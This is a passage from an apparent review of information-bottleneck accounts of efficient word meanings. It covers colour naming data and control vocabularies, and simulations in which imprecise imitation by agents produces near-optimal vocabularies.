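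They made 39 variants of each language by shifting its whole naming pattern around the 40 columns of hue on the colour chart. A rotated language has the same number of words, with the same shapes and blurred edges on the chart, but the words cover different hues. Of the real languages, 93% were more efficient than all 39 of their variants. The other 7% were more efficient than most of their variants, and their most efficient variants were small rotations. The share that beat every variant rose to 98% when a uniform need replaced the inferred one, which might have favoured the real languages because it came from the unrotated data.

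Rotating a language's colour vocabulary makes it less efficient because the chips are irregularly spaced in CIELAB, where saturated yellows, for example, stick out from the rest. The words of real languages fit these irregularities better than shifted words do.

The second set of alternatives was 1,800 artificial vocabularies with 3 to 20 words. Each word was centred on a randomly chosen chip and had its own random spread, which could be wide in one direction and narrow in another. Their average loss was 0.33, against 0.18 for the real languages. With a uniform need, the averages were 0.36 and 0.24. The two groups overlap, however. English has a loss of 0.42, which is worse than the average artificial vocabulary, although it is more complex than most other languages in the study.

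### Resemblance to the optimal vocabularies

Zaslavsky and colleagues compared each language with the optimal vocabulary at its best-fitting β and found an average distance (gNID) of 0.18. The average was 0.47 for their adaptation of the earlier approach, which measured complexity by the number of major colour words. The gap almost disappears if only the most common word for each chip counts, with distances of 0.31 and 0.32 on the older measure, normalised information distance. The bottleneck's advantage is therefore that it predicts where speakers disagree, which the earlier approach cannot do because its optimal categories have sharp boundaries.

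Agarabi, spoken in Papua New Guinea, and Dyimini, spoken in Ivory Coast, have six main colour words each and similar vocabularies, but Dyimini speakers agree on which chips are blue, while Agarabi speakers agree much less. The model places both languages just past the point on the bound where a blue category appears, with Agarabi at a slightly lower β, where the category is still weak. It predicts low agreement about blue for β between 1.026 and 1.033, and speakers of several other languages in that range, including Aguacatec in Guatemala and Berik in Indonesia, also show low agreement.

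The scores of individual languages show that lying near the bound and resembling an optimal vocabulary are different things.

| Language | Main colour words | Best-fitting β | Efficiency loss ε | gNID to the optimal vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ese Ejja (Bolivia) | 7 | 1.038 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Kamano-Kafe (Papua New Guinea) | 6 | 1.043 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| English (United States) | 11 | 1.085 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
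| Ejagam (Nigeria, Cameroon) | 3 | 1.022 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Chácobo (Bolivia) | 4 | 1.020 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Karajá (Brazil) | 5 | 1.027 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

English is far from the bound but divides up colours much as its optimal counterpart does, whereas Chácobo is close to the bound but differs considerably from its counterpart.

The theory fails mainly on languages with about three colour words, such as Ejagam. As β rises from 1, the optimal vocabularies acquire a yellow category first, followed by black, white and red. The main categories of the simplest WCS languages are black, white and red, and none of these languages has the dominant yellow category that the model predicts. Yellow also appears early when need is uniform, so the likely cause is the irregular spacing of the chips. The order also depends on the model of perception, since the red category appeared much earlier when Zaslavsky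 and colleagues replaced CIELAB with CIELUV, another colour space.

Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages are slightly suboptimal but still efficient, since all of them lie close to the curve. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the attested three-word systems are a good solution that a community can reach more easily than the best one. Under either explanation, the bound predicts how efficient the vocabularies of the simplest languages are, but not which colours their words cover.

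### Language change

The bound also predicts how colour vocabularies change as β increases. Berlin and Kay proposed in 1969 that languages add colour words in a fixed order: dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue, then the rest. Apart from yellow, the optimal categories split off in roughly this order. Each new category appears gradually. At first, another word is still the most common name for every chip it covers, so a chart of the most common names would not show it. Zaslavsky and colleagues found such a hidden green category in Culina, a language of Peru and Brazil.

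This evidence comes from comparing different languages at one time, so it does not show that any single language moved along the curve. Records of one language at two dates give more direct evidence of change. Nafaanra, spoken in Ghana, had three main colour words when WCS fieldworkers recorded it in the late 1970s. In 2022 Zaslavsky, Karee Garvin and others compared those records with naming data collected about forty years later. Speakers had come to make finer distinctions, and the vocabulary was still near the bound, which was unlikely in simulations of random drift. However, this is only one language, and it gained words while contact with English was increasing.

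The 2019 study of containers and animals by Zaslavsky and colleagues looked for a similar sequence in animal names. In 1984 the anthropologist Cecil Brown had proposed six stages from data on 144 languages. At the first stage a language has no general words for kinds of animal. Words for fish, bird and snake come next, in any order, followed by a word for mammals and a word covering both worms and insects. The sequence of optimal animal vocabularies reproduced parts of this hierarchy. Critics had already questioned the hierarchy because much of Brown's data was coarse, so the agreement supports only a broad tendency.

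### Containers, grammar and kinship

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the theory on household containers, which are made by people and whose names depend on more than a few perceptual features. They used the names that 32 Dutch and 30 French speakers had given to 192 pictures of bottles, boxes, jars and similar objects. The efficiency loss was 0.16 for Dutch and 0.18 for French, with β about 1.2. For each language they made 10,000 scrambled versions, which kept the naming pattern but shuffled which containers it applied to. The scrambled versions had average losses of 0.29 for Dutch and 0.31 for French, and none had a lower loss than the real language. The real languages were also much more similar to the optimal vocabularies, with a gNID of 0.11, compared with more than 0.55 for the scrambled versions.

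Scrambling is a weaker test than rotation, because a rotated colour word still covers neighbouring colours, whereas a scrambled container word covers an arbitrary mixture of objects. Doing better than scrambled versions therefore shows mainly that people use the same word for similar containers. The optimal vocabularies also missed some details. For example, both separated the kinds of container that French calls *bouteille* and *flacon*, a distinction Dutch does not make. Dutch and French are closely related, so they provide little evidence about the world's languages in general.

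The same study included 30 people who spoke both Dutch and French. Their naming patterns in the two languages were more alike than those of monolinguals, but their losses were about the same, at 0.17 in each language. Speakers may save effort by making their two vocabularies similar, though Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated that this reduced the vocabularies' combined complexity by only 0.16%. In *Bilinguals exhibit semantic convergence while maintaining near-optimal efficiency*, Taliaferro, Imel and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case of languages whose category boundaries do not coincide, and again found convergence with little loss of efficiency. They reached the same conclusion in a follow-up, *Bilinguals exhibit semantic convergence while remaining communicatively efficient* (2026).

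Researchers have extended the method to grammar. Carlsson and colleagues list studies that found near-optimal systems of person (the distinctions between words like *I*, *you* and *they*), number, tense and evidentiality (the grammatical marking of how a speaker knows something). *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) examines spatial prepositions in translated texts and offers preliminary evidence that the translators' choices are more efficient than random or counterfactual ones.

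In domains like these, the researcher has to decide how easily speakers confuse one meaning with another, without an equivalent of the standard colour space to rely on. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* calls some of the existing choices ad hoc. Because people do not normally mistake their mother for their younger brother, the paper removes the uncertainty and treats the meaning and the state as the same thing. Accuracy then equals complexity, so every vocabulary lies on the bound, as it would in the four-state world if speakers saw every state perfectly. The kinship vocabularies of English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese all lie on it, but so would one with a single word for grandmothers and younger brothers.

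Being on the bound is therefore not evidence of efficient design in this version of the kinship test. The distances reported in the paper come from simulated listeners who misinterpret words between 0.1% and 2% of the time, and communication moved further from the bound as the error rate rose. The paper's contribution to the study of real vocabularies is a separate need distribution for each language, estimated by counting phrases like "my mother" in large collections of text. Measured this way, the three European languages are similar. Vietnamese uses less of the complexity available to it and conveys less information, even though it has different words for older and younger aunts.

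### Random vocabularies that beat real ones

The controls described so far make human languages look special. Carlsson and colleagues found a simple way to generate colour vocabularies that score better. For each word they picked a random chip as its prototype. The probability that a speaker uses the word for a given colour then falls off with the squared distance between the colour and the prototype in CIELAB:

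S(w|c) ∝ exp(−η ‖x_c − x_w‖²)

Here x_c and x_w are the positions of the colour and the prototype, and η sets how sharply the probability falls. Every word in a vocabulary has the same η, drawn at random between 0.001 and 0.005. Carlsson and colleagues generated 100 vocabularies for each size from 3 to 10 words and kept only those whose complexity was within the range of the WCS languages.

The median loss of these 800 vocabularies was 0.09 bits, and as a group they were significantly more efficient than the WCS languages. To find out how many resembled a real language, the researchers chose three WCS languages and three random vocabularies that looked clearly different from them. They used the smallest gNID among these pairs, 0.29, as their threshold. By this standard, 38% of the random vocabularies resembled no WCS language, and these were also more efficient than the real languages. The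 threshold is a judgement based on a few examples, so the exact percentage is not important, but many vocabularies are clearly both efficient and unlike any language in the survey.

These random vocabularies probably did well, while the 1,800 in the 2018 study did badly, because of the rule that generates them. In an optimal vocabulary, the probability of a word falls with β times the divergence between the speaker's belief and the word's interpretation. If the interpretation is roughly a bell curve around the prototype with variance s², the divergence grows with the squared distance from the prototype. The optimal rule then matches Carlsson and colleagues' rule when η = β/(2s²), apart from a factor for how common each word is. At β close to 1, their range of η corresponds to variances between 100 and 500, which is plausible for words that cover many chips, since a speaker's belief about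 a single chip has a variance of 64.

Carlsson and colleagues' vocabularies thus have nearly the right form from the start, and only the positions of the words are random. In the 2018 study, every word had its own spread, so a broad word could cover colours far from its centre. Some of those vocabularies also had up to 20 words, with no limit on complexity.

Human vocabularies are also at a disadvantage because their encoders come from a few dozen people who make mistakes, disagree and sometimes use rare words, while the random ones come from a smooth formula. When Zaslavsky and colleagues counted only the main colour words of each language, the average loss fell from 0.18 to 0.14, so rare words account for part of the gap. A rotated language keeps all the noise of the original, so comparing a language with its rotated versions is the fairer test of whether its words are in good places. Carlsson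 and colleagues showed that other places can be about as good.

### Why there are so many near-optimal vocabularies

There are many good solutions because F subtracts accuracy from complexity. Both are convex functions of the encoder, which means that mixing two encoders never gives a value higher than the average of their values. A convex function has no separate valleys, so a search that always moves downhill cannot end up in the wrong one. But the difference between two convex functions can have many valleys.

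Two vocabularies can be equally efficient but dissimilar. Suppose that six equally common hues form a ring, and that a speaker who sees one hue gives it a probability of 0.6 and each of its two neighbours 0.2. One vocabulary has three words, for hues 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. Another has three words, for hues 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1. The second is a rotation of the first, so both have a complexity of 1.58 bits and an accuracy of 0.86 bits. Yet the gNID between them is 0.63, more than twice the threshold at which Carlsson and colleagues call two vocabularies dissimilar.

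A community halfway between the two would use each vocabulary half the time. Hues 2, 4 and 6 would still have one word each, while hues 1, 3 and 5 would have two. Complexity would fall to 1.08 bits and accuracy to 0.62. At β = 4, F is −1.87 for each original vocabulary and −1.41 for the mixture, which is worse. Speakers who moved gradually from one vocabulary to the other in this way would communicate less efficiently during the change, so a community that has settled on one has no incentive to start.

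Real colours are less regular than the ring, so one arrangement usually scores slightly better than another. The rotation test can detect a difference for this reason. But many arrangements score within a few hundredths of a bit of the best, and a community under pressure only to be efficient could end up with any of them.

Defenders of the theory can point out that the optimal vocabularies are far more human-like than this argument suggests. Random prototypes produce many kinds of good vocabularies, but the best vocabulary at a given β usually resembles the real language, except mainly for the simplest languages. Resemblance to the optimum is therefore better evidence for the theory than a low loss, as long as the human data did not shape the optimum.

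### Convexity and ease of learning

Colour categories in the WCS tend to be convex, in the geometric sense used for the sim-max game. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argued in 2020 that convex colour categories are easier to learn, which could explain why languages have them. Carlsson and colleagues asked whether convexity and ease of learning are enough to distinguish human vocabularies from others.

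They measured convexity with a ratio devised by Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik. For each word, they found the smallest convex region of CIELAB that contains all the chips the word covers, then calculated the share of chips in that region that have the word as their usual name. A share of 1 means that the category is perfectly convex. To measure ease of learning, they trained a neural network on 300 colour-name pairs from a vocabulary, which left it to generalise to the remaining chips, and then compared the network's vocabulary with the original by gNID.

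For comparison, they also created vocabularies whose categories depend only on hue. A vocabulary with three words divides the hue circle into three equal slices, each running from the palest colours to the darkest. One word might cover pale pink, orange and dark brown.

The hue-based and random-prototype vocabularies were highly convex. The real languages were too, though slightly less so, possibly because of noise in the data. The network also learned the artificial vocabularies at least as well as the real ones. But the hue-based vocabularies were not especially efficient. Pale colours of different hues lie close together in CIELAB, as do very dark ones, so dividing colours by hue separates close colours and groups distant ones. Convexity therefore guarantees neither efficiency nor a human-like vocabulary. It is still a useful minimum requirement, and according to Carlsson and colleagues,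 proponents of the convexity argument are comfortable treating it as necessary but not sufficient.

### How need and noise affect the evidence

The choice of need distribution matters most for the claim that optimal vocabularies look human. Under a uniform need, the average gNID between a language and its optimal vocabulary is 0.39, and under a need estimated from objects in photographs it is 0.40. Both are above the 0.29 that Carlsson and colleagues used to mark a clear difference. The random vocabularies in the 2018 study have an average gNID of 0.47 to their own optima under a uniform need, so real languages are only modestly closer to theirs. The close resemblance, a gNID of 0.18, appears only when need comes from the naming data.

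The inference is not simply circular, because the method that Zaslavsky and colleagues used to infer need does not by itself make a language efficient. It tends to raise a language's complexity, which an efficient vocabulary should keep down. Their test on held-out languages also guards against fitting the peculiarities of single languages. But the inferred need would still reflect something that all the languages share for a different reason, such as a feature of human vision that CIELAB describes badly.

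In *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effects of perception and need. Edward Gibson and colleagues had argued in 2017 that languages name reds and yellows more precisely than blues and greens because people need to talk about warm colours more than cool ones. To see what perception alone would produce, Zaslavsky and colleagues grouped 80 chips by their distances in CIELAB, with as many groups as each language had words. These artificial vocabularies were also more precise for warm colours, so greater precision for warm colours does not prove greater need. When need was estimated from photographs, the precision of the artificial vocabularies across the chips correlated at 0.73 with that of the real languages.

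They then inferred need from the artificial vocabularies in the same way as from the real ones. In theory, words should convey the colours people need most with the greatest precision, and the relationship should be a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The need inferred from the artificial vocabularies fitted the real languages poorly, with a correlation of 0.32. The need estimated from photographs, without any naming data, fitted well, with a correlation of 0.83. This is the best evidence that real communicative need has influenced colour words. Yet optimal vocabularies based on the photographic estimate are no more human-like than those that assume all colours are needed equally. Zaslavsky and colleagues suspect that the estimate gives too little weight to black and white, which rarely stand out in pictures but are named in every simple colour vocabulary.

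The claim that languages lie near the bound is more robust than the best-fitting β. The average loss stays between 0.13 and 0.26 across all the communicative needs, colour spaces and noise levels that Zaslavsky and colleagues tried, and adding small random errors to every meaning changed almost nothing. The best-fitting β at the noise level they preferred suggests that languages weigh accuracy and complexity almost equally. At the higher level used in earlier studies, the same naming data would suggest that speakers accept nearly two bits of complexity for one bit of accuracy, and the average gNID rises to 0.31.

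## Simulations of populations that learn by imitation

Human vocabularies lie near the information-bottleneck bound, but the measurements that established this don't show how they got there. One possible explanation is imitation, since speakers who copy the words that work for others could develop an efficient vocabulary without aiming for one. To test this, researchers simulate populations that start with random vocabularies and copy one another for many rounds, then measure how close the resulting vocabularies are to the bound.

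### How a successful word spreads

Most models of imitation build on the replicator equation. Suppose that 40% of speakers use a certain word for some state, and that the word earns an average payoff of 0.6 with the listeners they meet. Biologists would call this payoff the word's fitness. If the average fitness of all the words in use for that state is 0.5, the word's share in the next round is

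new share = old share × fitness / average fitness = 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.48

The word spreads from 40% of speakers to 48%. If the other speakers all use one rival word and payoffs stay the same, the word's share will be 56% after the next round, and eventually everyone will use it. Payoffs rarely stay the same, however, because listeners learn by the same rule and a word's fitness depends on how they currently interpret it. A word that nobody uses stays at zero, however good it is, because the equation only multiplies existing shares.

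Franke and Correia derive the replicator equation from a model of copying. Occasionally a speaker reconsiders the word for one state, observes what a randomly chosen speaker says in that state, and adopts that word with a probability equal to its expected payoff. In the example, speakers adopt the word at a rate of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the chance of seeing it multiplied by the chance of adopting it. Its current users adopt whatever word they see at a rate of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the net gain is 0.04. Dividing by the average fitness of 0.5 gives 0.08, the rise from 40% to 48%. The replicator equation therefore describes the same process at a faster rate.

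Agents in this account copy one word in one situation. In some earlier models of language evolution, such as Martin Nowak and David Krakauer's 1999 model, offspring acquired a whole vocabulary from a parent. Franke and Correia consider copying single words more plausible, because an imitator sees only how someone named one thing on one occasion.

### Reward learning follows the same equation

The replicator equation also describes an agent who learns alone from reward, if the agent learns slowly enough. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, studied a rule in which an agent chooses among options at random and then shifts some probability towards the option just chosen. If the chosen option w had probability π(w) and earned a payoff u between 0 and 1, the new probabilities are

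π(w) + δu(1 − π(w)) for the chosen option, and π(v) − δu π(v) for every other option v,

where δ is a small step size. Take a speaker who uses the word from the earlier example with probability 0.4. In the 40% of rounds in which the speaker chooses it, its probability rises by 0.6 × 0.6δ = 0.36δ. In the other 60%, the alternatives earn 0.433 on average, and the word loses 0.4 × 0.433δ = 0.173δ. The average change is 0.144δ − 0.104δ = 0.04δ, which is the same 0.04 that came out of copying. One learner's probabilities therefore drift in the same direction as a population's shares.

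Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the result precisely. As the step size shrinks to zero and the number of rounds grows to match, the learner's path approaches the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite stretch of time. The theorem does not cover where a learner with a larger step size ends up in the long run. Börgers and Sarin also found that their more general learning model follows the replicator equation only under certain conditions, and that otherwise probability matching also affects learning.

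The urn learners of the signalling game also follow the rule above, but with a step that shrinks as the urn fills. Adding r balls for the chosen option to an urn that holds T moves that option's probability a fraction r/(T + r) of the way to 1. Urn learners therefore follow the replicator equation more and more slowly, which helps explain why the two models agree in the simplest game.

The equivalence weakens for other kinds of learner. For an agent that sometimes explores by choosing at random, Garrido-Merchán gives an equation with a second term that pulls the agent towards using all options equally. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports that such exploration can change which outcomes are stable. The size of the learning steps can also matter. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos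 compare three step-by-step models, including one of pairwise imitation, that all approach the replicator equation as the steps shrink. They show that the models can behave very differently even in games with two players and two options. They use congestion games, in which an option becomes less rewarding when more people choose it. Agents in a signalling game gain by agreeing, so the risk of such differences is probably smaller there, but results about imitation are still only a guide to what reward learners will do.

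### Copying through imperfect perception

The models described so far assume that imitators know exactly which state they are observing, but people are much less reliable. Franke and Correia cite an experiment by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky in which two people learned to identify 16 semicircles that differed slightly in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. Over more than 9,000 trials, one answered correctly about 44% of the time and the other about 35%. Franke and Correia therefore built a version of the replicator dynamic, called imprecise imitation, in which agents confuse similar states.

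Let p(y|x) be the probability that an agent takes state x for state y. If the states are whole numbers on a line and the noise is a bell curve with a variance of 1, an agent sees the right number 40% of the time, each neighbouring number 24% of the time, and each number two steps away 5% of the time. A round of the game then has five steps:

1. The world is in state a.
2. The speaker perceives it as y.
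3. The speaker says word w with probability S(w|y).
4. The listener, on hearing w, decides on state z with probability R(z|w).
5. Noise affects the listener's response too, so the listener actually picks b.

Both players earn exp(−γ(a − b)²), which is 1 if the listener picks the true state and falls towards 0 as the listener's choice moves away from it. The payoff precision γ sets how quickly it falls. A listener who is ten numbers off earns 0.90 when γ is 0.001 and 0.37 when γ is 0.01.

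Speakers who believe they are seeing state x update their use of word w by the rule

S′(w|x) ∝ C_S(w|x) · U_S(w|x)

The sign ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1 over all words. The first factor is the probability that an imitator who sees x hears someone say w:

C_S(w|x) = Σ p(a|x) p(y|a) S(w|y)

The sum runs over all possible true states a and all states y that the other speaker might perceive. Noise enters twice. The imitator sees x when the state is really a, and the speaker whom the imitator copies may see a as yet another state, y. The second factor is the payoff the imitator can expect from saying w:

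U_S(w|x) = Σ p(a|x) R(z|w) p(b|z) exp(−γ(a − b)²)

The sum runs over the true state, the listener's intended choice and the listener's actual choice. It depends on R, so a word is worth copying only if current listeners understand it in a useful way.

Listeners follow a parallel rule, R′(z|w) ∝ C_R(z|w) · U_R(z|w), with

C_R(z|w) = Σ p(z|b) p(b|y) R(y|w)
U_R(z|w) = Σ P(a|w) p(b|z) exp(−γ(a − b)²)

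In the first line, another listener hears w and decides on y but picks b, which the imitator perceives as z. In the second line, P(a|w) is the probability that the true state is a when a speaker says w, so listeners favour interpretations close to the states speakers usually mean by w. Without noise, C_S and C_R reduce to the current shares S and R, and both rules become the ordinary replicator equation.

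Suppose that numbers run from 0 to 99 and that all speakers say *few* for any number they perceive as 49 or below and *many* for anything higher. Because perception is noisy, when an imitator perceives 49, the speaker it copies has also perceived 49 only 28% of the time and 50 or more 36% of the time. The imitator therefore hears *few* only 64% of the time, although every speaker follows a sharp rule. Suppose also that listeners take *few* to mean about 25 and *many* to mean about 75, and that γ is 0.001. *Few* then has a slightly higher payoff at 49 (0.56 against 0.51), but weighting by payoff raises its share only from 64% to 66%. A single round of copying blurs the boundary, and payoff does little to restore it. At 45 or below the imitator almost always hears *few*, so copying barely changes the middle of the category.

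Franke and Correia simulated games with two words and between 6 and 90 states, with 50 runs for each combination of settings. In one run with 90 states and no noise, the population had not settled after 200 rounds, and each word covered several separate stretches of the line of states. With a little noise, the population settled after 99 rounds on two connected categories with a gradual transition between them. Its payoff was 95% of the best possible, compared with 99% in the run without noise. Across all the settings, enough noise always led to connected categories.

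Noise also made separate populations more alike. In a game with 6 states and no noise, two runs ended with payoffs of 99% and 89% of the maximum. With more noise, the vocabularies that emerged in different runs were very similar, and up to a point speakers from one run could communicate better with listeners from another. Franke and Correia describe this as generalisation without agents who generalise. O'Connor's urn learners had to be programmed to extend a success to neighbouring states, but here successful words spread to neighbouring states because agents confuse the states.

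### The first tests of efficiency

Franke and Correia measured payoff, but a vocabulary with a high payoff is not necessarily efficient. Imel (2023) scored evolved vocabularies for efficiency in *The evolution of efficient compression in signaling games*, using ten states, ten signals and no perceptual noise. Some populations followed the plain replicator dynamic for up to 200 steps, and pairs of urn learners played for a million rounds. Imel tested six levels of how strictly the game rewarded precision, with 100 runs at each.

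This study compared vocabularies with the rate-distortion curve, which gives the smallest possible error at each level of complexity, instead of the information-bottleneck bound. It measured complexity as the information that the listener's choice carries about the speaker's state, and error as the average squared distance between that choice and the state, so the listener's mistakes counted against the vocabulary.

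Most vocabularies ended near the curve, and they were usually more efficient than versions with randomly shuffled signals. But complex vocabularies were often far from the curve, possibly because some populations were stuck in partial pooling. The replicator dynamic also sometimes produced very inefficient simple vocabularies, depending on where the population started. The evolved vocabularies tended strongly toward low complexity, which Imel found striking and left to future work to explain.

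*Noisy Population Dynamics Lead to Efficiently Compressed Semantic Systems*, a workshop paper from the same year (Imel, Zaslavsky and colleagues, 2023), reported that noisy perception can lead to more efficient vocabularies. In the full study, published in March 2026, Imel and colleagues therefore replaced the plain replicator dynamic with imprecise imitation and dropped the urn learners. They also used ten times as many states and words and scored the vocabularies against the information-bottleneck bound.

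### A hundred numbers and a hundred words

The states in the 2026 study are the numbers 0 to 99, all equally likely, and there are 100 words. The numbers could stand for positions on any scale, such as quantity of dots or brightness. Perceptual noise has a variance of 1, as in the examples above. Identifying one of 100 equally likely numbers takes 6.64 bits, and the noise removes about 2 bits of the speaker's information, so no vocabulary can have an accuracy above 4.61 bits.

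The researchers ran the simulation at 100 values of γ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁸ to 10. At the lowest γ, a listener who is off by 99 numbers is rewarded almost as much as one who is exactly right, while at the highest, a listener who is off by one gets almost nothing. They used eight random starting points for each value, for a total of 800 runs of up to 100,000 steps. Populations usually settled within 40,000 steps, but those with γ near 10⁻⁶ did not settle. Populations also settled more slowly near 10⁻², and efficiency loss was higher near both values. The researchers suggest that the system's behaviour may change abruptly there.

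The populations ended close to the bound at every level of the payoff precision γ, which determined where on the bound they ended. Complexity, accuracy and the trade-off parameter β that best fits the final vocabulary all rose with γ. The rank correlation with γ was about 0.99 for each, where 1 would mean that a higher γ always went with a higher value. Plots of the most common word for each number look similar for the evolved and optimal vocabularies.

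The payoff precision γ may explain a community's position on the bound, which the best-fitting β only describes. γ is a property of the situation in which agents talk, and it exists before they have any vocabulary. If people in one community need to be more exact than people in another, the model predicts that they will develop a more complex vocabulary and that both communities' vocabularies will stay near the bound. Nobody has measured γ for a real community, so this prediction is untested.

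Two results are less favourable. No run reached an accuracy of 4 bits, although a separate word for every number would have given 4.61 bits and, with γ at 1, the highest payoff. Efficiency loss, the population's distance from the bound, also increased with the precision the game demanded (γ), with a rank correlation of 0.93.

Accuracy and payoff rose as words took on meaning, and complexity rose by roughly the minimum needed for each gain in accuracy. But efficiency loss jumped during the first 100 steps, more so at high γ, before it fell again, so the populations did not approach the bound steadily. A population that stopped learning early would have a noticeably worse vocabulary than one that continued.

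### Why complexity stays low

Agents copy words that bring higher rewards, which usually raises accuracy, but the update rules don't refer to complexity. They don't penalize speakers for using many words or listeners for learning them, so a population could in principle use far more bits than its accuracy requires. The simulations therefore produce low complexity without assuming it.

Imel and colleagues' tentative explanation is that noisy imitation blurs the boundaries between words and so reduces complexity indirectly. The limit on accuracy is consistent with this idea, but they did not test it by varying the noise, which was the same in all 800 runs of their main simulation.

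A rough calculation supports the explanation for numbers away from the ends of the scale. Suppose that words are evenly spaced along the line and that the use of each word follows a bell curve with variance s around a central number. Each round of copying adds noise of variance 1 twice, which widens the curve to variance s + 2. If only an exact match earns anything, and listeners' interpretations are as spread out as speakers' words, the payoff for a word follows a bell curve with the same centre and variance. Selection by payoff multiplies these two curves, which halves the variance to (s + 2)/2. A population that starts with a separate word for each number has s = 0, and s then rises to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 over the first three rounds and settles at 2. With looser payoffs, the same reasoning gives s = √(4 + 1/γ).

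This vocabulary has the form that the bound requires. A speaker's belief has a variance of 1, and a word's interpretation has a variance of s + 1. The divergence between the two grows with the squared distance between their centres divided by 2(s + 1). In an optimal vocabulary, the probability of a word falls exponentially with β times this divergence, which makes its use a bell curve with variance (s + 1)/β. This equals s when β = 1 + 1/s. The population should therefore come to rest on the bound, at approximately

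β = 1 + 1/√(4 + 1/γ)

Imel and colleagues say that γ and β are not mathematically related and treat the link between them as an empirical finding. The formula closely approximates the values they measured.

| Payoff precision γ | Payoff for a guess ten numbers off | β from the formula | Best-fitting β in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 1.032 | 1.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.098 | 1.098 |
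| 10 | 0 | 1.494 | 1.508 |

The calculation also accounts for the limit on accuracy. When s is 2, a word's interpretation has a variance of 3, compared with 1 for a speaker's belief. This reduces accuracy by ½ log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits, from 4.61 to about 3.8. Noise reduces complexity by more, about 2.5 bits, from 6.64 with a separate word for each number to about 4.1.

The calculation implies that the population reaches the bound partly because perceptual noise and payoff both fall off as bell curves. Following earlier work in psychology, Imel and colleagues use the same formula for both but set separately how fast each falls. In a game that rewarded telling odd numbers from even ones, imitation might not lead the population to the bound. The calculation starts from an orderly vocabulary, so it does not show how a population that starts with random words reaches the bound, and it cannot explain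 why efficiency loss rises with γ. Populations that start in disorder may end with unevenly spaced words, which would matter more when the game demands many fine distinctions.

### What the controls rule out

Imel and colleagues compared the evolved vocabularies with two alternatives. They created the first by shuffling the numbers in each final vocabulary, so that the naming pattern for 20 might move to 27. The shuffling ranged from very mild, with numbers trading places mostly with their neighbours, to almost completely random. The evolved vocabularies were more efficient than the shuffled ones.

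This comparison is fairly weak, like the one with scrambled container names. All the numbers are equally common, so shuffling them lowers accuracy without changing complexity. Beating the shuffled vocabularies mainly shows that imitation produces connected categories, which Franke and Correia had already found. A harder test, which would show how much imitation adds, would use invented number vocabularies that are already orderly, like Carlsson and colleagues' random colour vocabularies.

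The second alternative was another evolutionary model, which Nowak and Krakauer proposed in 1999. Each agent in a finite population has a full vocabulary and talks to every other agent, as speaker and as listener. Agents who communicate more successfully have more offspring, and the offspring learn by sampling a parent's words. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), a review of such models, explains that these populations converge on a common language but can often get stuck with synonyms or one signal for several objects.

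In the 2026 study, populations that followed this model were much less efficient than those that learned by imprecise imitation, and even less efficient than the shuffled vocabularies. Some of their words carried a good deal of information about the state, but their complexity was higher than this accuracy required.

It is hard to say what caused the difference, because the two models differ in almost every respect. The Nowak-Krakauer populations had 20 agents and ran for only 100 generations, because longer simulations would have taken too much time. The others were infinite and ran for up to 100,000 steps. Nowak-Krakauer offspring heard ten samples for each meaning and ten for each word, which adds a good deal of chance in a vocabulary of 100 words. Only exact matches earned a payoff and agents perceived every number perfectly, so they had no reason to give neighbouring numbers the same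 word, even though vocabularies that do so score higher.

Imel and colleagues tried to make the comparison closer by varying γ and adding perceptual noise. Varying γ had no systematic effect on the complexity or accuracy of the Nowak-Krakauer vocabularies, and even a little noise weakened selection so much that the words carried almost no information. So all-or-nothing payoffs are probably not the whole reason for the failure. However, the study does not include a run of imprecise imitation in a population of 20, or of the Nowak-Krakauer model with thousands of agents and generations. The comparison shows that some models of evolution fail to produce efficient vocabularies, but it does not identify which feature of imprecise imitation makes the difference.

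### What the model leaves out

Imprecise imitation assumes an infinite population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The population's starting point therefore determines how it changes, and only the initial vocabularies are random in the 800 runs. Real communities are finite, so words can disappear by chance. They also have neighbourhoods and social groups, so dialects can form.

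Rare random changes can also help, eventually leading the finite populations that Fox and colleagues studied to efficient codes. The proof relies on the fact that when one agent changes vocabulary in the signalling game, its own success changes by half as much as the population's total success, so whatever helps one agent also helps the group. However, Fox and colleagues call a code efficient if it conveys as many states as possible, without any limit on complexity. They also point out that models of infinite populations approximate large finite ones only over a limited time. Since imprecise imitation can need tens of thousands of steps to settle, a finite population might drift away from the predicted path before then.

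The model describes population averages and gives little information about individuals. Each agent always uses the same word for a given perceived number, so the blurred boundaries between words come from differences between agents and from misperception. Agents revise their word for each number independently of their words for other numbers, so one agent's vocabulary could be quite irregular even if the population average lies near the bound. The scores for human languages likewise describe an average speaker. Imel and colleagues note that efficiency in a population does not imply that its members are trying to be efficient.

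The simulations covered a single, artificial domain. Preliminary runs in which some numbers were much more common than others, instead of all being equally common, gave qualitatively the same results. A test against real number words would also need things like measured similarities between quantities and a way to build large numbers out of smaller ones, as *forty-two* does. The study doesn't compare its simulated vocabularies with that of any actual language, so its evidence is limited to how close they come to the bound and how much they resemble optimal vocabularies.

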